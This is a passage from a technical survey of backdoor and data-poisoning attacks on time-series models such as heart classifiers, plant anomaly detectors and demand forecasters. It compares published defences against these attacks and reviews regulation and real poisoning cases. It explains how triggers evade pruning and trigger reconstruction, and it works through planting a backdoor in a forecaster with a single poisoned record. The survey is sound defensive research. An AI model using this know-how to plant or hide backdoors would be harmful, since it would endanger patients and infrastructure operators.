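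Industrial equipment often has physical interlocks that work without the anomaly detector. A float switch can stop a pump when a tank is full, even if the level sensor reports that the tank is empty. SWaT recordings cannot show whether such a device would have prevented the overflow. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the safety limits did stop the plant, but a shutdown was the attacker's goal. Interlocks can thus prevent an explosion or a flood but still leave the owner with lost production.

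Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai doubt that redundant meters offer much protection. Two level sensors on the same tank may come from the same supplier and be equally easy to reach, so an attacker who can falsify one can probably falsify both. Sensors that measure different quantities are a better check. If a tank has a base of 2 square metres and receives 1 cubic metre an hour more than it releases, its level must rise by half a metre an hour. A steady level reading would conflict with the flow readings, and poisoned training data cannot change this physical relationship.

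Regular retraining makes the poisoning attack on SWaT possible, but retraining on fresh clean data may also weaken a backdoor, as it did when Meng and colleagues retrained a brain-signal model. The benefit is smaller if the plant keeps the poisoned recordings and reuses them each time it retrains. Before installing a retrained detector, the plant can replay a fixed set of recorded faults and compare the scores with those of an older, trusted version. This would reveal whether poisoning has taught the detector to accept a wider range of readings as normal, but it would miss a backdoor that the recorded faults don't trigger.

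## Defence tests on classifiers

A defender can remove suspicious training data, repair a trained model, or alter each input before the model classifies it. Most of the defences tested on time-series classifiers come from image research, and each relies on an assumption about how backdoors behave. An attack's designers usually ran these tests themselves, so they chose the defences and their settings.

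### Methods from image research

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $y$, the defender searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that push trusted windows $x$ into that class:

$$\min_{m,p}\; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

The mask value $m_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of reading $i$ the pattern replaces, and the second term keeps the mask small. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, it is probably the target label. The defender scores each mask by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.48 times the median distance. A score above 2 raises an alarm.

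Suppose a five-class heartbeat classifier needs masks covering 60, 55, 65, 58 and 7 of the 140 readings. The median size is 58 and the median distance from it is 3, so the last class scores about 11.5. The defender then adds the reconstructed pattern to correctly labelled windows and retrains the model on them. The method assumes that one small, fixed pattern works on every window. The score is useless with two classes, because both masks are equally far from the median and always score about 0.7.

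Fine-pruning assumes that the neurons responsible for the backdoor are inactive on clean data, as some were in the BadNets street-sign detector. The defender runs trusted windows through the model, deletes the least active neurons and retrains the rest. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) assumes instead that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to small changes. The defender searches for small changes to the neurons that greatly raise the loss on clean windows, then prunes the neurons responsible.

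A defender with the training data can also filter it, on the assumption that poisoned samples form a separate group inside the network. Activation clustering looks for that group directly. Spectral filtering gives each window in a class the score

$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the network's internal representation of the window, $\bar r$ is the class average and $v$ is the direction in which the representations vary most. The defender removes the windows with the highest scores. "Spectral" refers here to the direction $v$, which comes from a matrix decomposition, and has nothing to do with the frequencies in the signal.

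### Results against TSBA

Jiang and colleagues tested the first three methods against their own attack, TSBA, and against the simple triggers they had compared it with. The table shows how much each defence lowered attack success across the 13 datasets, in percentage points.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 42–62 | 38–55 | 44–62 |
| Power-line noise | 25–42 | 59–74 | 62–77 |
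| TSBA, attacker controls training | 0–3 | 2–4 | 5–9 |
| TSBA, data poisoning | 1–5 | 3–8 | 6–9 |

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger is a single small pattern. The power-line noise is the same in every window but covers the whole signal, so a small mask cannot reproduce it, and Neural Cleanse removed only about half of its effect. TSBA's triggers also cover the whole signal, and they differ from window to window, so there is no single pattern to reconstruct.

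Neither property explains why pruning fails, since both pruning methods worked well against the noise. Jiang and colleagues think that TSBA's triggers mix deeply with the clean signal inside the network. This is plausible because the generator searches for changes that the classifier already responds to. The backdoor may therefore use neurons that are neither idle nor unusually sensitive. Some triggers may also fool a clean model, so removing the backdoor would not stop them.

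The patch results suggest that Jiang and colleagues excluded windows already in the target class from TSBA's success rates, a point that was uncertain earlier. On BirdChicken, which has two classes, Neural Cleanse cut the fixed patch's success from 52% to zero while clean accuracy rose slightly. If target-class windows had counted, the repaired model would still have scored around 50%. The benchmark success rates on two-class datasets therefore probably do not need to be lowered to account for such windows.

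However, eight of the 13 datasets have only two classes, and on those Neural Cleanse cannot identify the target label by its usual score. The paper does not explain how the defence found the label, and the researchers may have supplied it.

### Conflicting results for fine-pruning

Two later papers found that fine-pruning weakens TSBA much more than the original TSBA paper reported. They are FreqBack, by Huang and colleagues, and *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, by Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), which introduces the E2ABL defence and has the same lead author as the TSBA paper. All three papers used the UWave gesture data.

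| Test on UWave | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA paper, attacker controls training | 98.0% | 94.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| TSBA paper, data poisoning | 72.5% | 68.3% | 87.3% | 82.9% |
| FreqBack paper, attacker controls training | 99.0% | 55.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |
| E2ABL paper, data poisoning | 94.1% | 54.7% | 89.7% | 73.7% |

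The amount of pruning cannot fully explain the difference, because the TSBA and FreqBack papers both pruned 30%. Huang and colleagues poisoned half the data, retrained the model for ten passes after pruning, and averaged the results over five networks. The E2ABL paper used a larger network and kept pruning until clean accuracy fell below a set level. No experiment varies these choices one at a time.

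TSBA's resistance to fine-pruning is therefore less certain than the original test suggests. But the larger reductions came with a drop of 16 to 18 points in clean accuracy on UWave, and even then the trigger worked more than half the time. All three papers promote either an attack that resists fine-pruning or a defence that competes with it, so their authors had some reason to favour a weak result for fine-pruning.

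### Defence trials on FreqBack

Huang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 15 backdoored models for each attack, one for each combination of five networks and three datasets with at least four classes. They lowered the alarm threshold to 0.8 because they found triggers in time series hard to reconstruct. Even so, the defence identified the correct target label for only four of the TSBA models and three of the FreqBack models.

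They report no results for clean models, though such a low threshold could flag many of them. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 60% of clean four-class models would have at least one class far enough below the median to be flagged.

A version of Neural Cleanse adapted to FreqBack did better, finding the correct label for 10 of the 15 models. It pulls the reconstructed trigger's spectrum towards the model's frequency heatmap. Removing the backdoor was harder, and after retraining the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time on five of those ten models. It stopped working completely on one, TCN on UWave, but that model's clean accuracy fell from 87.5% to 31.8%.

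Huang and colleagues conclude that FreqBack withstands even a defender who knows how it works. A buyer might read the same results more favourably, because a buyer who can identify a backdoored model can reject it without repairing it. This more favourable reading depends on the unreported false-alarm rate.

Fine-pruning reduced FreqBack's average success with a single target label from 97–100% to 59–95%, depending on the dataset. The lowest figure was for UWave, where clean accuracy also fell by 26 points. The researchers also tried feature shift tuning, which resets the model's final layer and retrains the whole network. It performed poorly, but they gave it only 2% of the clean data, which for UWave meant about seven windows for eight classes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would work with more data.

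### Unlearning suspicious windows

Dong and colleagues designed a defence against their own attack, TrojanTime. They noticed that triggered windows produce unusually strong responses in the later layers of a backdoored network, which is a version of the assumption behind spectral filtering. The defence ranks windows by the strength of this response, treats the top 5% as poisoned and retrains the model for 20 passes to minimise

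$$L(\text{remaining windows}) - \alpha\, L(\text{suspicious windows}).$$

The minus sign makes the model less likely to give the suspicious windows their current labels. The weight $\alpha$ falls from 10 to 1 during training. The results below are averages over two networks and three triggers.

| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
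| ECG5000 | 74.9% | 15.1% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| TwoPatterns | 48.6% | 2.5% | 86.1% | 93.6% |
| Coffee | 76.9% | 29.5% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| BirdChicken | 93.3% | 53.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% |

The defence worked well on the two larger datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute its failures to training sets of about 20 windows, where 5% is a single window. Some of the improvement on Coffee is illusory. In two of the six Coffee tests, attack success fell to zero while clean accuracy fell to 46.4%, exactly what a model would score by giving every window the non-target label.

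The rise in accuracy on TwoPatterns suggests that part of the defence's effect came from ordinary retraining, since TrojanTime had damaged the model by training it on artificial data. Testing the defence without the unlearning term would show how much that term adds.

The defence also fits the attack's threat model poorly. The 5% setting was for data that was 10% poisoned, but a TrojanTime attacker changes only the model's weights, so the victim's own data would contain no triggered windows. The defence would then unlearn clean windows, unless the victim had collected triggered inputs after deployment.

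### Training safely on poisoned data

E2ABL works during training and needs no trusted data. It builds on Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which relies on the observation that networks often learn a backdoor faster than the real task. A second output layer, or "head", branches off from the early part of the network and trains alone for two passes. The defence then scores each window by how quickly its loss fell:

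$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{L_{i-1} - L_i}{(i-1)^2},$$

where $L_i$ is the loss after pass $i$, so early drops count most. A poisoned beat whose loss goes from 1.6 to 0.3 to 0.1 scores 1.35, while an ordinary one that goes from 1.6 to 1.2 to 0.9 scores about 0.48.

The 20% of windows with the highest scores go to the second head, and the main head trains on the rest. For the most suspicious 1%, the defence treats the second head's most frequent prediction as the attacker's target label. It then relabels those windows with the main head's top prediction among the other labels and returns them to the main head's training data. It updates these groups after every pass and discards the second head at the end.

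Jiang and colleagues compared E2ABL with ABL, fine-pruning and distillation. In distillation, the backdoored model learns to imitate a copy retrained on a little clean data. Each cell gives TSBA's success rate under data poisoning, followed by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | No defence | Fine-pruning | Distillation | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | 97.7 / 83.5 | 63.2 / 62.2 | 57.6 / 71.3 | 24.1 / 79.2 | 16.9 / 81.5 |
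| ECG5000 | 98.7 / 98.1 | 58.7 / 63.5 | 45.2 / 74.6 | 10.8 / 91.7 | 8.6 / 94.8 |
| UWave | 94.1 / 89.7 | 54.7 / 73.7 | 48.5 / 77.1 | 15.3 / 84.8 | 14.6 / 89.3 |

E2ABL reduced the success rate of two versions of the TimeTrojan attack to below 3%. With no attack, it changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so a developer who only suspects poisoning loses little accuracy by using it. But most of the protection comes from ABL. Compared with ABL across all the time-series tests, E2ABL lowered attack success by a further 1.6 points on average and raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

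These are the best results against TSBA in the tests described here, but they come from the team that designed the attack. The attack's success rates without a defence, 94 to 99%, are also well above the 69 to 89% that the TSBA paper reported for the same datasets under data poisoning, and the E2ABL paper does not explain the difference.

The defence also relies on the model learning poisoned windows unusually quickly, which may not always happen. The TSBA paper argued that simple triggers are hard for time-series models to learn, so the model might not learn some poisoned windows faster than clean ones. An attacker could also design a trigger that the model learns slowly, but the tests here did not include one. On images, letting fewer than five poisoned samples into the main head's data noticeably strengthened the backdoor. The method further assumes that less than 20% of the data is poisoned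 and that the attacker uses one target label.

Newer defences for classifiers seem to be rare. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the subject was unexplored, although E2ABL had appeared in 2024.

### Smoothing, resampling and band limits

A filter can weaken a trigger without anyone finding it first. For example, a five-point moving average replaces each reading with the mean of itself and its two neighbours on either side. A wave that repeats every $w$ readings keeps this fraction of its height:

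$$\frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi/w) + 2\cos(4\pi/w)}{5}$$

Dong and colleagues used power-line triggers with wavelengths of 5, 10 and 20 readings. A five-reading moving average would remove the first but leave 65% of the second and 90% of the third. It would also shrink a sharp heartbeat peak with readings of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 to 40% of its height, and the classifier may need that peak.

Smoothing is unlikely to work well against TSBA, whose triggers Jiang and colleagues describe as smooth. Band-limiting removed one version of Professor X's EEG trigger but not the version designed to survive a filter. Resampling would leave a slow trigger in place. Neither the TSBA paper nor the FreqBack paper tested any of these measures, so a defender would have to measure the loss of accuracy on their own data.

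A less disruptive option is to classify each window twice, once as recorded and once smoothed, and send it for review if the labels differ. The classifier keeps its normal accuracy, but reviewers spend time on false alarms. If smoothing changes the label of 15 out of 300 trusted windows, about 5% of ordinary windows will need review.

### What a few hundred trusted windows can do

A defender who also has the training data can use trusted windows to check its labels. Suppose the hospital from the first example trains a small model on 300 trusted heartbeats and runs it on the 1,000 suspect ones. If the model is 90% accurate and the ripple doesn't affect it, its predictions will differ from about 90 of the 100 false labels and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Removing those 180 windows leaves 820, of which about 1.2% are poisoned. In the ECG experiment in *SoK*, poisoning 1% of the data was too little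 to plant a working backdoor. This check would miss clean-label poisoning, and perhaps TSBA triggers, if they also fool the small model.

The hospital can then train with E2ABL and use the trusted windows to measure accuracy, though not attack success. To test the defence, it could plant its own trigger in a copy of the data and see whether E2ABL removes it, but the real trigger may behave differently.

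Someone who receives only the finished model cannot check labels or use E2ABL, and faces the stronger attacks, in which the attacker controlled training. If they have trusted windows, they can still try Neural Cleanse, pruning or distillation. In the distillation test on ArabicDigits, which used roughly 330 clean windows, TSBA still had a 57.6% success rate and accuracy fell by 12 points. That backdoor came from data poisoning, however, not from an attacker who controlled training.

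Training a replacement may be better. Huang and colleagues' clean models reached 91 to 96% accuracy on the Epilepsy dataset after training on only 220 windows, so a few hundred trusted windows may be enough to replace the purchased model on an easy task. On a harder task, the small model can at least be used to check the purchased model's outputs. A buyer with no trusted windows can only filter the inputs or compare the purchased model's outputs with those of a model from an unrelated supplier.

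## What is known from deployed systems

There seem to be no public reports of backdoors in deployed time-series, sensor or forecasting models. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because the public record is limited. Poisoning attacks have affected other kinds of deployed models, and there is some evidence of how a tampered model could reach a hospital or industrial plant.

### Real poisoning attacks

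*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three real cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious emails would get through. Attackers also submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to make it misclassify that family.

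None of these cases involved industrial or medical sensor data, and Vassilev and colleagues do not describe a trigger in any of them. The Gmail attack most resembles Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning of the water-treatment detector. All three systems kept learning from new data, so the attackers could supply training examples without breaking in. A plant detector that retrains on recent readings has a similar weakness, although the attacker would first have to control a sensor. A heart classifier that its manufacturer trains once and then leaves unchanged does not have this weakness.

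Real attackers may also prefer simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing optimised changes. Someone who can already write false readings into a plant's network may likewise see little reason to plant a backdoor first. A backdoor requires access to both the training and the later inputs, which is another reason to expect few real cases.

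### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

A backdoor becomes publicly known only if someone recognises it and reports it. Few operators seem to audit their signal models for backdoors, and the usual accuracy test can't reveal a backdoor if the test data doesn't contain its trigger.

A linear forecaster shows this exactly. Suppose a utility predicts electricity demand $\hat y$, in megawatts, from the temperature $T$ and a maintenance flag $s$:

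$$\hat y = a + bT + cs$$

The flag is 0 in all 10,000 genuine records, and fitting the model to them gives $a=900$ and $b=-20$. An attacker adds one record with a temperature of 10, a flag of 1 and a demand of 400. From the temperature alone, the model would predict 700. Least-squares fitting matches the added record exactly by setting $c=-300$, and leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged because $c$ affects no other record. The forecaster's error on ordinary data does not change, but anyone who sets the flag to 1 lowers the forecast by 300 megawatts.

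A reviewer who checked the flag column would notice the odd record at once, but a trigger spread faintly over many channels would be harder to find. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* that one poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor linear regression, linear classifiers and two-layer neural networks. Their proof does not extend to the deeper networks used in most of the experiments on signals, and in the ECG poisoning test even a 1% poisoning rate was too low.

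An error caused by an active backdoor could pass for an ordinary mistake, since classifiers miss some arrhythmias and forecasting models make errors on some evenings even without a backdoor. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the exact window of readings and a copy of the model that processed it.

The number of backdoors that could be in use without any reports depends on how often people find and report them. Suppose each one had an independent 5% chance of being reported. With ten backdoors in use, the chance of no reports would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With 100, it would be about 0.6%. At that assumed rate, the absence of reports is good evidence that there aren't 100 backdoors in use, but poor evidence that there aren't ten.

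### How models and data reach an operator

Many operators receive a model as part of a product. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), describes industrial controllers that run small pretrained models to detect anomalies, and vendors that build models into their devices to predict changes in grid frequency. The buyer of such a device has no part in training the model, and attacks such as TSBA were most reliable in that situation.

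Vendors may also hold the operator's data, and anyone with permission to modify training data can poison it. The agencies advise operators to find out who can view or modify their training data, especially if a vendor has remote, cloud or offshore access to it.

Public hubs are another source of models. TrendAI writes in *Exploiting trust in open source AI* that Hugging Face and GitHub host models "with minimal vetting". In *Silent Sabotage*, Trend Micro describes extracting AI models from exposed container images (ready-to-run software packages). Some of the images came from "smart city" companies working on face recognition, and one contained settings for a traffic-inspection model. Trend Micro reports that the weaknesses were found before attackers exploited them. Both sources are security vendors with a commercial interest in such warnings, and their evidence concerns AI models in general.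 It is unclear how many hospitals, wearable makers or industrial plants use models from public hubs.

Shared datasets create a similar exposure because many researchers train on the same heartbeat, activity and water-treatment recordings, so one altered copy could affect many models. Old public archives have some protection because users can compare a new download with earlier copies. New hospital recordings and readings that thousands of people upload from their watches have no earlier copies to compare with. Practitioners in the survey cited earlier said outsiders could reach little of their training data, but outsiders supply the data in crowdsourced wearable datasets.

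### Malicious code in model files

Rapid7, a security company, reports that attackers used model files on Hugging Face to deliver remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer. The files used pickle, a Python format for saving the state of a program. Opening a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. This is a different threat from a backdoor in a model's learned weights.

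Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer that opens the file. It could, for example, steal a hospital's patient records while the heart classifier in the same file labels every beat correctly. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, like the weights of any other model, and involves no extra code.

Malicious code in a model file and a backdoor in the model's weights also need different defences. A scanner can look for suspicious instructions in the file, and a format that stores only numbers prevents hidden code from running when the file opens. Neither would stop a backdoor learned in training. A checksum would catch either kind of tampering if it happened after publication, but not a backdoor that the original publisher trained into the model. Rapid7 found that attackers use model hubs to reach victims, but its findings are not evidence of backdoored weights.

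### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data ("data poisoning") or pretrained components ("model poisoning"). The article does not name time-series models or any other type of model, and it sets no specific test or limit for attack success.

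Suppliers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but a backdoored model can have excellent accuracy. The *Article 15* checklist, a German research institute's (Fraunhofer FOKUS) interpretation of the law, also includes reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. However, a test with noisy or missing readings would probably not contain an attacker's trigger. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the provisions and hope to inform the standards and benchmarks meant to add detail to them.

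Paragraph 5 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase clearly covers an outsider who poisons a hospital's data, but less clearly covers a supplier that trains a backdoor into its own product.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices.

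The amendment also narrows which systems the high-risk rules cover. An AI system that only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically a "safety component" if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. A forecaster that only helps a utility buy cheaper power might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though most of the damage in GridTroj's simulated attacks came from higher costs. Machinery is no longer on the list of products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk rules, and the EU will need further legislation to set rules for those components. The future requirements for an anomaly detector built into a machine are therefore less certain than those for one built into a medical device.

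### US rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. The draft lists data poisoning among the threats to AI-enabled devices, according to *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), by the law firm Hunton. A manufacturer's application should cover data management, model development, validation, performance monitoring and cybersecurity, among other topics, according to *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The recommendations are nonbinding, and the draft's pages are labeled "Not for Implementation".

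The FDA's separate guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is final. It gives recommendations, but section 524B of the US law on medical devices makes some of the documentation compulsory. According to *FDA cybersecurity guidance summary 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, makers of "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet, must supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components, and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale. The FDA may put an application on hold if it lacks this information. The guidance also recommends a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how.

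Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* says the FDA's cybersecurity guidance does not mandate specific technical measures. Hogan Lovells's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists authenticity, integrity and secure updates among the security objectives for cyber devices. Measures that meet these objectives can stop an intruder from replacing a heart monitor's model during an update. They would not reveal a backdoor that the manufacturer unknowingly trained into the model from poisoned recordings, because the manufacturer's signature would be valid and the device would install the model. A bill of materials could help trace a pretrained model to its source if the manufacturer lists models as well as ordinary software.

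Both documents cover medical devices in general, so they would be relevant to an ECG classifier or a fall detector sold as a medical device, but probably not to an ordinary step counter.

### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's voluntary taxonomy covers backdoors in the most detail, with separate entries for backdoor poisoning, clean-label backdoors and poisoned models from suppliers. Its list of common data types includes images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables, but not time series. Its discussion of poisoning does include industrial signals, describing attack detectors that retrain on plant data. Kravchik and colleagues exploited this retraining.

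Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to restrict access to training data, check the data for poisoned samples and keep records that prove where it came from. They also describe ways to reconstruct triggers and inspect finished models, but warn that most such defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. The trials on TSBA and FreqBack support this warning for signals.

Without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. If a clinic's recorder adds a faint ripple to every trace and nearly all of the clinic's patients are healthy, a classifier whose training data includes these traces could learn to associate the ripple with "normal", much as it would if an attacker had planted it. Records of where each trace came from could help to tell the two cases apart, but the model's weights alone could not. Vassilev and colleagues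 call designing models that withstand poisoning by suppliers a critical open problem, so regulators have no established test to certify that a purchased model is free of backdoors.

### Guidance for industrial plants

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which the NSA (2025) and other agencies helped to write, comes closest to covering the models discussed here. It lists anomaly detection, predictive maintenance and grid frequency prediction as uses of AI, and includes data poisoning among the threats. The agencies also note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than the control of physical equipment.

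The agencies advise plant owners to ask vendors how a product uses AI, where its models come from and where they are hosted. Contracts should let the operator switch off AI features, and vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Testing should begin on separate equipment and move to more realistic systems, including real hardware, before the model enters production. They also recommend regular attack exercises and a return to conventional control if the AI's performance falls below a set threshold.

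Some of this advice would help even against a backdoor that nobody had detected. Conventional control limits the damage from a wrong output, and logs of the model's inputs and outputs would preserve the readings an investigator needs to look for a trigger. The performance threshold is less useful, because a backdoored model performs normally when its trigger is absent.

The agencies also recommend continuously refining models with new plant data, although such retraining made the water-treatment poisoning possible. They advise validating models in simulation before deployment. Like replaying recorded faults, this could expose a detector that ignores ordinary faults, but it probably would not expose a backdoor.
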